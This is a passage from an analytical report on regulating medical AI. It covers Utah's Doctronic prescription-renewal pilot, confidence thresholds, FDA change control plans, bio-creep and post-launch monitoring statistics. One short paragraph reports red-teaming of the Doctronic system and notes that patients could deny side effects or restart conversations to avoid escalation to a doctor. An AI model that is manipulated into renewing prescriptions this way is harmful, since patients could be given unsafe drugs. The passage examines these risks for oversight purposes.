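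The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and the state told them they should have acted in a public meeting. It also argued that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, the AI asks the questions a doctor would ask, and a licensed physician reviews every decision in phase one.

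That is a reasonable answer to a request for immediate suspension, but it covers only the phase in which doctors check every renewal. The board's concern about automatic renewals applies to phases two and three, and for those the state could promise only that Doctronic would first have to demonstrate "consistent safety". The board and the office have since set up a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

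The board may also overestimate the quality of ordinary care. According to the state's memorandum, covering doctors often work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most US states can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. Refusing a renewal is also risky, because people who run out of medicine get sicker. The state therefore decided not to recommend requiring Doctronic to obtain a full health record before each renewal. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and such a requirement might exclude many of the people the service could help most. The state instead recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and note why any decline.

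However, the memorandum also concedes that missing information does the most harm in long-term treatment, which is the kind Doctronic renews. The memorandum relies on the drug list to make up for this, and says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin and statins, and the memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins.

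The state proposed fixed rules for some riskier drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the system would have to ask the patient about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, recent use of painkillers that interact with the drug, and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. Renewing chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would require a recent blood test. The screening questions still fail if a patient forgets or conceals something.

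### Outside criticism and deliberate misuse

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, called for stronger oversight in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum. Mello wrote that the pilot had meaningful safeguards but that little evidence about the system's performance existed before launch. The main study in Doctronic's proposal compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations and found that their treatment plans matched in 99.2%. Even if the doctors' plans were all correct, four mismatches in 500 are compatible with an error rate of 1.8%. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe.

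Mello also criticised the lack of plans for independent evaluation, and warned that patients might miss check-ups, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to get people to come in. Liability was another concern, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The state has responded to some of this criticism by publishing the May results, beginning the outside evaluation and proposing to delete the malpractice disclaimer. It now says it forbids broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm in its pilots, and it requires companies to self-insure or buy cover for harm caused by AI. Mello later joined the state's group of healthcare AI advisers.

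Some of the criticism concerns what happens after the pilot. TechTarget reports that Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a tool accepted for one use is changed or used more widely with less scrutiny than it first received. The state has since approved pilots in which AI systems treat acne and deliver physical therapy, and in its slides it asks the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The acne pilot's stages are stricter than Doctronic's. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription, and the system can move to the next stage only after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the conditions in which it must not prescribe.

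An outside firm also red-teamed Doctronic's system, meaning it tried to make the system misbehave. An update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the firm found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that separate blocks prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs. After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In the cases where doctors disagreed with the AI, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most.

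Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but usually not how often it will happen. But attackers and typical users are harder to tell apart for prescriptions than for most software. A patient who badly wants a renewal has a reason to deny side effects, and can restart the conversation if their first answers get them referred to a doctor.

### Where the pilot stands

In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare confirmed in about August that the pilot was still in phase one. The 12-month term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new state decision. In early December it was not publicly clear whether the pilot had continued or whether any group of drugs had reached phase two.

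As of the last confirmation, the pilot had tested an AI system only with human review of every output. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state expects companies to publish each quarter the current phase, the results that triggered each step, and how often doctors disagree with the AI compared with how often they disagree with each other. This information would let outsiders judge a decision to move to the next phase.

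### Releasing only the confident outputs

Utah's phases remove review from every renewal in a group at once. An organisation can instead remove it only for the outputs the system is least likely to get wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction. The system gives each output a confidence score, releases it if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a human reviewer. Coverage is the share of outputs released, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

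Suppose the clinic sorts a month's 10,000 drafts by confidence, and 100 of them are seriously wrong:

| Confidence | Drafts | Seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 3 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 10 |
| Low | 2,000 | 87 |

If doctors read every draft and catch 70% of the errors, 30 wrong replies reach patients. If the clinic releases the high-confidence drafts unread, patients get the 3 errors among them and the 29 that doctors miss among the other 97, for a total of 32. The clinic releases 60% of drafts unread (the coverage), and 0.05% of those are wrong (the selective risk). Doctors read 4,000 drafts instead of 10,000, and if the extra time helps them catch 75% of the errors, the total falls to 27, compared with 30 when they read everything.

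These results depend on the score ranking dangerous drafts low, though it needn't be an accurate probability. If the score were no better than chance, the 6,000 released drafts would contain 60 errors instead of 3. Developers can derive a score from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, from a second model's assessment, or from how consistently the system answers a repeated question. Each method is better at detecting a model's uncertainty than gaps in its knowledge. A model that never learned that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease may give the same wrong answer every time, and so appear certain. Fixed rules, such as Utah's questions about bleeding, are useful because they escalate a case regardless of the model's confidence.

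### Choosing the threshold with a guarantee

A clinic that tries many thresholds on the same test cases and keeps the one that looks best will tend to overestimate how well its system performs. It can avoid this by fixing the threshold first and then testing it on new cases. To show a selective risk below 0.1% by the 3/*n* rule, it would need 3,000 released drafts with no errors, which means testing 5,000 messages at 60% coverage.

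Conformal risk control is a statistical method that chooses the threshold and supplies a guarantee from the same set of cases. The clinic decides on the largest acceptable risk, α, and collects *n* graded cases that it didn't use to build the system or the score. For each possible threshold, it counts the dangerous drafts that the rule would have released, *k*. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

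(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

If no threshold qualifies, doctors keep reading every reply. The method guarantees that the probability of the next message getting a dangerous reply that no doctor has read is at most α.

If the clinic already had the next message and its grade, it could choose the threshold so that at most a share α of all *n* + 1 cases were dangerous releases. If the new message is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its chance of being a dangerous release would be at most α. Because the clinic doesn't have the grade yet, it counts the new message as a dangerous release, which can only make the threshold stricter.

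For example, suppose the clinic has 1,999 graded drafts, 20 of them dangerous, and sets α at 0.2%. (*k* + 1)/2,000 can be at most 0.002, so the rule may release at most three of the dangerous drafts. If the four highest-scoring dangerous drafts scored 0.97, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.88, the clinic must set the threshold just above 0.88. If 1,200 of the 1,999 drafts score higher than that, it can release about 60% of its replies without review.

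The 0.2% is a share of all messages, including those that go to a doctor. Among the released replies alone, the risk could be 0.2%/0.6, or about 0.33%. The basic method can't directly guarantee the second figure, because it only works for quantities that never rise as the threshold gets stricter. A stricter threshold can't add dangerous releases, but it may remove a larger share of the safe replies than of the dangerous ones, which would raise the error rate among the released replies. The method can weight errors by severity, so that a fatal dose counts for more than a wrong appointment time.

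The method also needs many graded cases to show that errors are rare. Even if the rule would have released no dangerous drafts among the *n* graded cases, 1/(*n* + 1) must be no larger than α, so a guarantee of one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 cases. The rule of three requires 30,000 because its guarantee is stronger. This method's guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of cases the clinic might have collected, so a clinic that happened to collect an unusually easy set will run a higher risk than α without knowing it. Stricter versions of the method limit the chance of this but need more cases.

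The guarantee also assumes that the graded cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This is roughly true of messages from the same patients, about the same things, to the same version of the system. It may not hold once patients know a machine will answer in seconds and write differently, and a new foundation model invalidates the old scores. Errors that graders miss weaken the guarantee, as they weaken the rule of three. Because α limits the average risk over all messages, the risk for one group, such as the patients on the blood thinner, can still be high unless the clinic sets a separate threshold for that group, based on enough of its own cases.

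With 250 graded requests, the lowest risk this method could guarantee Utah for a group of drugs is 1/251, or about 0.4%. The May percentages imply that in 250 requests, the AI would recommend about 16 renewals that the first doctor questioned. If those counted as failures and the state accepted a 1% risk, the rule could release only one, and the AI would have to escalate the other 15. If only the five or so that neither doctor approved counted as failures, it would still have to escalate four. Unless its confidence score separated those cases from the rest almost perfectly, it would also have to escalate many sound renewals, but Doctronic hopes to escalate fewer requests.

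## Approving changes in advance: predetermined change control plans

If the maker rewrites one sentence of the system's instructions after the clinic's test of 30,000 cases, patients get replies from a version nobody has tested. Repeating the whole test would show whether the edit did any harm, but grading takes about 1,000 hours. With monthly changes, grading would take about 12,000 hours a year, roughly the full-time work of six clinicians.

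The maker could avoid this by never changing the product, and *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, reports that makers generally do lock their devices after authorisation. But a locked system keeps its faults, and its advice goes out of date when guidelines change. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker make planned changes without a new application. The plan describes the changes and the tests they must pass, and the FDA authorises it together with the device.

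### From new applications to plans

Without a plan, the maker of a 510(k) device must file a new notification before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or any major change to the intended use. The maker of a high-risk device must file a supplement to its approval. Software that could improve every month would need repeated applications, so makers have a reason to leave it unchanged.

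In its 2019 proposal for adaptive software, the FDA suggested that makers file a list of planned changes and a protocol for making them safely. Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before any statute provided for them. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that exempts a change from a new application if it follows an authorised plan. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

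According to FDA slides on generative devices, a device with a predetermined change control plan has to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A manufacturer therefore can't use the plan to promise later fixes for a device that falls short at launch.

### What a plan contains

The FDA's 2024 guidance divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and its expected performance. It also states whether software or people will carry out the change, how often, and whether every user will get the same version. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. At the clinic, one change might shorten the replies and another add a warning about fainting. Each could be harmless alone, but together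 they might produce short replies that leave out the warning.

The protocol has four components:

| Component | What the maker sets out | Example for the clinic's system |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect new cases, establish the right answers and keep test cases away from developers | New patient messages, graded by clinicians who don't work on the product |
| Retraining | Which parts may change, and what triggers a change | Retrain after collecting 50,000 new messages |
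| Performance evaluation | Measures, pass marks and statistical tests | No more missed emergencies than before, within a stated margin |
| Update procedures | How it will release the change, inform users and monitor the result | A notice to the clinic, and a way to restore the previous version |

If a change fails its test, the maker must record the failure and must not release the change. The maker may retest if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. This exception is reasonable, but a maker under pressure to release will look hard for such a cause, and each retest is another chance to pass by luck. The maker runs the test, decides whether the product passed, and keeps the records, and the FDA does not intend to re-review the adequacy of changes that followed the plan when the maker submits its next application.

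### Changes inside and outside the plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors the heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity to unstable episodes may not fall more than a set margin below the original's.

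Suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two points, so the floor is 88%. The retrained version gives far fewer false alarms and detects 89.5% of 2,000 test episodes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.2% to 90.8%, all of it above the floor, so the maker can release the new version without an application. If it had tested only 500 episodes, the same 89.5% would have had an interval starting at about 86.8%, and the change would have failed.

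In the FDA's second scenario, the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. To do so, the maker must submit a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Testers would have to decide how early a useful warning must come, and how to count an alarm when a nurse intervenes and the patient never becomes unstable.

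A change can also fall outside the plan because the maker departs from the protocol. In another FDA example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a planned change but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it also has to submit a new application. By the same reasoning, the clinic's supplier probably couldn't replace clinician graders with a language model partway through a plan that specified clinicians. A device changed in breach of its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" legally, and the FDA can seize it.

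In the example closest to the clinic's question, the maker of software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions wants to offer a version directly to patients. The FDA would require a new application because the change brings many risks that the plan doesn't address. Planned changes must also stay within the device's intended use. A maker therefore probably couldn't use such a plan to stop having doctors review drafts. Utah's agreement with Doctronic does schedule that kind of change in advance, but it suspends state licensing rules and has no bearing on what the FDA would accept.

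### Where plans work well, and how many devices have them

The intensive care monitor suits a predetermined change control plan because its maker can specify the change, the measure that should improve and the measure that must not get much worse. The FDA recommends that plans contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The maker updated the software under a plan that the FDA authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker also had to show that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in both training and testing.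 The argument's fourth premise, that the system stays as tested or its changes are tested too, can hold for a device like this.

Few makers have used predetermined change control plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024 and found that 28, or about 17%, had a plan. More than half of these were in radiology, where many products are used to answer a narrow question about an image. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025, also found that most makers don't use plans, and called this a "missed opportunity". The low use also means that regulators have little experience of how updates under a plan turn out.

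### Why generative devices are harder to plan for

Hall Render lists the parts of a generative device that can change after launch: the model, the prompts (written instructions to the model), the retrieval method, the guardrails, the software that coordinates them and the user interface. The FDA recognises that makers may struggle to specify such changes fully in advance.

Makers often edit prompts in response to faults they didn't expect. Suppose patients complain that the clinic's replies are alarming, and an engineer adds the instruction "Reassure the patient where appropriate". The tone improves, but the system now reassures some patients with chest pain. The maker couldn't have listed this edit in its plan a year earlier, because it didn't know about the complaints. It could have listed "edits to the instructions" as a category, but that would cover everything from correcting a typo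 to telling the system to recommend doses.

New retrieval sources cause a different problem. In an FDA example, a plan lets skin-lesion software work with new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software performs as well with them. A new drug database has no equivalent specification. It may be more accurate than the old one and still lead to worse replies, for instance if it lists doses per kilogram and the model treats them as total doses. If the publisher revises the database every night, the maker also has to decide whether each revision counts as a change to the device.

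After retraining its model, the monitor's maker can check the false alarms and the sensitivity. But retraining a language model can change behavior unrelated to what the retraining was meant to improve. For example, training the clinic's model on more kidney cases might improve its advice about kidney disease but also change what it says about pregnancy or how readily it sends people to hospital. Testers who check only the kidney advice would miss those changes.

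A more promising idea in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is to use the pre-launch competency examination as a baseline. After any change, the maker would repeat the examination and compare the results. The maker would have to specify what the device must still be able to do after a change, but wouldn't have to predict its edits. This suits prompt edits much better than a list of planned changes does.

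However, if engineers try fifty edits and keep the ones that raise the score, they gradually fit the product to the test questions. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it. The maker of the clinic's product could let developers see only whether the product passed, and could regularly replace some of the questions. Replacing questions would require paying for new cases and grading.

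### When the supplier changes the model

A device's maker may not know that the underlying model has changed. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA distinguishes between changes that the maker initiates and those that come from the model's continuing evolution or from the foundation model's developer. It is considering a range of controls, from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation would be hard to apply to a supplier that updates a general-purpose model on its own schedule, mostly for customers outside medicine.

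Makers usually guard against a supplier's changes to a model by version pinning, which means arranging to keep using one dated version. Their test results still apply while the supplier keeps that version running. When the supplier retires it, the maker has to move to another version by the supplier's deadline.

A clause requiring notice helps only if the notice is long enough. The clinic needs three months of shadow deployment to collect 30,000 cases from the new version, and more time to finish grading them. Any repair restarts the count. Thirty days' notice would be nearly useless, and even six months would leave little room for a second attempt. A maker that runs out of time must either launch a partly tested version or have a plan ready for bringing back review by doctors or switching the system off.

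Pinning may not cover everything the supplier controls. Hall Render notes that foundation models can influence a product's refusals, content policies and output format. A supplier might leave the model unchanged but tighten a filter on discussions of self-harm. A patient who has accidentally taken too many tablets might then get a refusal instead of advice to call for emergency help. A pinned version may also miss the supplier's later fixes.

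The FDA asked for comments on contractual and technical controls for detecting such updates. One technical control is to send the model the same few hundred messages every day and compare the replies. Because the replies are partly random, the maker has to compare rates rather than exact wording. The maker would quickly notice if refusals rose from 1% to 20%, but would almost certainly miss a rise in dangerous errors from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

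The FDA's paper also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A foundation model's developer would send the FDA confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to that information in their applications with the developer's permission. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results on healthcare benchmarks and commitments about updates. FDA reviewers could then examine a model once for many products.

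The commitments about updates would matter most for the fourth premise, because a reviewer could see whether the supplier had promised to keep a version available and announce changes. But the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device's maker would still have to show that its product is safe. The maker might never see the file's confidential contents, in which case it couldn't design tests for the known failures listed there. Participation would also be voluntary, and a supplier that earns little from medical devices may not think the work worthwhile.

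### Bio-creep

A product can deteriorate even if every update passes its test. No finite test can show that two versions are exactly equally good, so makers usually allow a margin. Suppose the clinic's system recognises 95% of emergencies, and each update may be up to one percentage point worse than the version it replaces. Ten updates can each pass and together lower the figure to 85%.

If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much less effective than the first. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the danger is greater for software because makers can change it quickly and easily.

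They simulated software that sorts patients into two groups, and compared rules for approving updates. An update had to be no more than five points worse on sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one of them. In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures took turns. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. The table shows the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end:

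| Rule for approving an update | Proposals that slowly worsen | Proposals that improve, then worsen and improve in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Allow no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When the proposals slowly worsened, comparing each one only with the latest approved version let sensitivity fall by about seven points over roughly nine updates. Comparing each one with the original version prevented nearly all of that loss, because small declines could no longer add up.

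But the original version is a poor standard once the product has become much better. In the second simulation, the original had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so almost any later version could pass, including ones much worse than the best so far. The rule approved more than 40 versions, and patients lost much of the earlier improvement.

The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the latest version. This limits how far performance can fall below the original, but still allows a long decline from a peak. Suppose a system initially scores 90%, improves to 96% and then loses one point with each update. With a one-point margin, every version down to 89% passes both comparisons. If the maker also had to compare each update with the 96% version, none below 95% would pass. The FDA asks makers how they will compare an update with "previously validated versions", which could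 include the best one, but it doesn't prescribe the method.

Comparing with every approved version also slows down good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated rapid improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was about 75% under that rule and 77% when updates had to match only the latest version. A maker could instead shrink the margin, but the number of cases a test needs rises with the inverse square of the margin. Cutting the margin from one point to a tenth of a point, so that ten updates can lose only one point in total, takes about 100 times as many cases per test.

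The risk that a bad update passes by luck also grows with each test, so the strict rule in the simulations limits how much of that risk the maker may take over a period.

Even this rule depends on stable conditions. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing over time, the strict rule ended with a sensitivity of about 63%, compared with 77% if the maker had never updated. Bad updates looked good when tested. The earlier guarantees hold only if new cases keep coming from the same distribution, so a follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), studies rules for data that change over time. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could analyse a product thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

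The simulated software had only two measures, while the clinic's system has dozens. Under a rule of this kind, an update that made replies kinder but was slightly worse on every other measure could still pass. The remedy also requires the maker to run both the new version and the original on this year's messages to compare them. If the foundation model's supplier has retired the original, the maker has only its old replies to old messages.

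### Planned changes in European law

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, the check that it meets the law's requirements, and needs a new one after any "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a change doesn't require a new assessment if the maker defined the change during the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

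The Act does not specify how much detail a maker must give about a planned change. A maker might describe one as "retraining on new patient messages with the same pass marks" or as "improvements to the model", and assessors have little guidance in the Act on whether the second is enough. Medical devices also fall under a separate EU regulation, which has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification". Under that regulation, makers manage changes mainly through their own quality systems and the notified body, the outside organisation that assesses the device. A change that counts as planned under one law may therefore still need attention under the other.

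In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles for change control plans. Under these principles, planned changes should be clearly defined and makers should be able to verify them. Makers can start from the same principles in all three countries, but the principles don't make an authorisation from one country valid in another. They also favour narrow, measurable changes, which suit the intensive care monitor, so they don't settle how a maker should plan for prompt edits or a supplier's new model.

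### Changes that no plan or test catches

Some changes never trigger testing because nobody decided to change the device. Lenz points out that under the FDA's quality rules, after release, a design change triggers verification, but a generative device may change continuously or perform worse without any distinct modification. For example, when a drug gets a new safety warning, advice that was correct last month can become dangerous. The maker can catch such failures only by monitoring the system in use.

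Other changes go through the process and pass because the test includes too few of the cases they affect. Suppose the maker edits the prompt to make replies shorter and runs an acceptance test on 1,000 random messages. Without the maker noticing, the edit also causes the system to give dangerous advice in 2% of replies to patients on the blood thinner from the earlier example. These patients send 0.5% of messages, so the test contains about five from them and has only a 10% chance of showing a failure. The original test of 30,000 cases would have contained about 150 and had a 95% chance of showing one. After release, the clinic would send about one of these dangerous replies a month.

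The maker could add 150 messages about the blood thinner to the acceptance test, but only if it suspected that shorter replies would affect those patients in particular. An acceptance test of 1,000 random messages that finds no dangerous errors supports an upper limit of 0.3% on the new version's overall rate of such errors. The limit of one in 10,000 was for the version the clinic has replaced, and it applies to the new version only if the edit had no important side effects.

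## Monitoring after launch in place of certainty before it

A fault that slips through a small acceptance test, like the one affecting patients on the blood thinner, may go unnoticed until patients are receiving the replies. The argument's fifth premise is that somebody then finds the fault and stops it before it does much harm. In August 2026 the FDA asked whether regulators could rely more on this premise. According to Innolitics, the agency is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after launch.

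### The case for the trade, and who bears the failures

Innolitics, a consultancy for companies seeking FDA clearance, has argued since 2024 for accepting less certainty before launch in exchange for monitoring afterward. A study before launch examines one version of a product on one group of patients, months before release, and the company has to pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring continues as the product and its users change, and it can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics's clients would save money under this approach, but the consultancy is right about the limits of testing before launch, because even 30,000 old messages can't include the questions that patients start asking only after launch.

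The main objection is that patients bear the early failures. Finding a dangerous reply to an old message during testing takes two minutes of a grader's time, whereas after launch somebody has to receive the reply before anyone can find it. According to the FDA's minutes of an advisory meeting in November 2024, Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen asked for both strong monitoring and stricter approval. Steinbrook wanted the agency to presume that some generative devices belong in Class III, the high-risk class, or to create more rigorous routes for them.

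The trade also changes the maker's incentives. A company that can't sell its product until a study is complete has a strong reason to finish quickly. Once the product is earning money, that reason is gone, and the company has an incentive to dismiss a worrying result as noise.

Lenz notes that the FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks, for premarket approval and De Novo requests, already allows data collected after launch to settle remaining questions about effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, however, the agency's device centre has been reluctant to authorise devices on that basis. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a count of decisions. The reluctance is understandable, since refusing a device is easier than withdrawing one that hospitals and patients have come to depend on.

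It isn't clear who would do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA asked how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. An earlier request for comments on monitoring AI devices, in September 2025, drew more than 100 responses. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted makers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed universal new requirements. According to 24x7 Magazine, the American Hospital Association suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance. If the FDA lightened premarket review without adding the heavier monitoring duties, patients would have less protection at both stages.

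At the 2024 meeting, Thomas Maddox warned that smaller and rural hospitals often lack the data systems for monitoring, so heavy requirements could keep AI out of the places with the fewest doctors. Leaving monitoring to the makers avoids that problem, but a maker may not know that a patient who received bad advice later went to hospital.

### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is trying a similar approach in its TEMPO pilot, which lets selected companies supply devices before authorisation. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the pilot accompanies a Medicare payment model for chronic disease, and the exemption covers only patients treated under that model. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten US-based manufacturers in each of four areas: two covering different groups of heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, one covering chronic musculoskeletal pain, and one covering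 depression or anxiety.

To qualify, a device must accompany clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not present a potential for serious risk. The FDA suggests that applicants supply evidence that the device is adequately safe and works as designed, reasons to expect some benefit, a plan for reducing risks and collecting data, and targets for patients' outcomes. It also suggests interim reports on adverse events and new risks, for example every six months. The agency expects participants to eventually apply for ordinary authorisation using the data they collect.

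So the FDA asks for some evidence about safety before the pilot, but lets much of the evidence about whether a device works come later. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), which announced Dexcom as the first participant in July, states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Limbic's voice agent is for Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. SonderMind is creating an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety. HypertensionOS, from Cadence Solutions, helps clinicians manage and adjust blood-pressure drugs. Cadence says its software is not intended for some patients, including those who have heart failure, are pregnant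 or are on dialysis. It also says that taking part in the pilot does not amount to FDA approval.

Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) cites unnamed critics who object that the companies largely define their own safety boundaries. This objection is partly unfair, because the FDA selects the participants and considers their plans for limiting risk. But people with significant depression may become suicidal, so it is debatable whether a voice agent for them presents no potential for serious risk. The required supervision applies to the patient's treatment, and a clinician can provide it without hearing every call.

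Consent is also a concern, because the FDA says that the requirements it might not enforce include informed consent and ethics board review. These usually protect people who receive an unproven device in a study. A patient who assumes that the device has been shown to work has not knowingly accepted its uncertainty in exchange for quicker help.

Reports every six months can show whether patients' blood pressure is improving, but they are much too infrequent to stop dangerous advice. The safety of a device in the pilot therefore depends on what its maker monitors between reports.

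### How many errors go out before a sample contains one

Crowell & Moring lists three monitoring tools from the FDA's paper: repeating the benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for signs of declining performance. Sampled review is the most direct, because clinicians judge what the system told real patients.

Suppose a service sends 2,000 replies a month, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous, and clinicians read a random 5% after they are sent. (Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets a rate of 5–10% for its last phase.) The clinicians' monthly sample of 100 replies has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, chance of including at least one dangerous reply. Over a year they read 1,200 replies, and the chance rises to 70%. By then, the service has sent about 24 dangerous replies.

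If clinicians review a 5% sample of replies, each dangerous reply has a one-in-20 chance of being reviewed, so on average the first one they see is the 20th the service has sent. For a 95% chance that they have seen at least one, the service must have sent 59. Neither number depends on the error rate. If errors are rarer, the same number of patients receive dangerous replies before the clinicians see one, but over a longer period.

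The clinicians must also recognise the error. If they notice 30% of the dangerous replies they review, roughly the rate for doctors in Biro's simulation, only 1.5% of all dangerous replies are both sampled and noticed. The average number of dangerous replies sent before the first is discovered rises from 20 to 67, and the chance of discovering any within a year falls from 70% to 30%.

A larger service finds faults sooner but may harm more people first. Suppose it sends a million replies a day and clinicians read 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. On average, 1,000 dangerous replies would go out before one landed in the sample. At the same error rate as the smaller service, the larger one sends that many in a day. The clinicians would therefore see a dangerous reply after about a day instead of ten months, but 50 times as many patients would have received one.

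Sampling works much better for common errors than for rare ones. At the 2024 meeting, Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice, described a study in which experts reviewed 3,000 reports from a generative system in use. They found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the AI-drafted conclusions, and in 1% after radiologists edited them (the FDA's minutes give 0.5% elsewhere). With 3,000 reports, reviewers can estimate a 4.8% rate to within about one percentage point. If the rate were one in 1,000, the same sample would contain about three errors, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02% to 0.29%.

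Kottler's figures also suggest that ending human review of each radiology report would increase serious errors at least about fivefold. Kottler concluded that generative AI may not be suited to working autonomously in radiology. Reviewing a sample of reports afterwards, however large, would not replace the corrections made when each report is reviewed, because it measures errors in reports that have already gone out.

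### False alarms and delay

One dangerous reply doesn't show that a system has become worse. If the service tolerates one dangerous reply in 1,000, its monthly sample of 100 should contain one about every ten months. The service therefore needs a rule for deciding when errors are frequent enough to act on. An ordinary significance test, repeated monthly with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years.

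Sequential tests deal with this by carrying evidence forward from one reply to the next. Suppose the service wants to know if its rate of dangerous replies rises from 0.1% to 1%. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart, a tool that factories have used since the 1950s, works as follows:

1. A running score starts at 1.
2. Each dangerous reply in the sample multiplies the score by 10, because such a reply is ten times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.
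3. Each safe reply multiplies it by about 0.991, which is 99% divided by 99.9%.
4. If the score falls below 1, it returns to 1. Otherwise a long good record would take many errors to overcome, and the chart would be slow to show a new fault.
5. When the score reaches a chosen limit, say 20, the service investigates.

With these settings, two dangerous replies trigger an alarm if they occur within about 180 sampled replies of each other. The table compares this chart with two simpler rules, assuming clinicians notice every dangerous reply they read.

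| Rule for raising the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise to 1% | Dangerous replies sent in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any dangerous reply | 10 months | 1 month | 20 |
| CUSUM score reaches 20 | about 6 years | about 2.2 months | about 44 |
| Two dangerous replies in one calendar month | about 18 years | about 3.8 months | about 76 |

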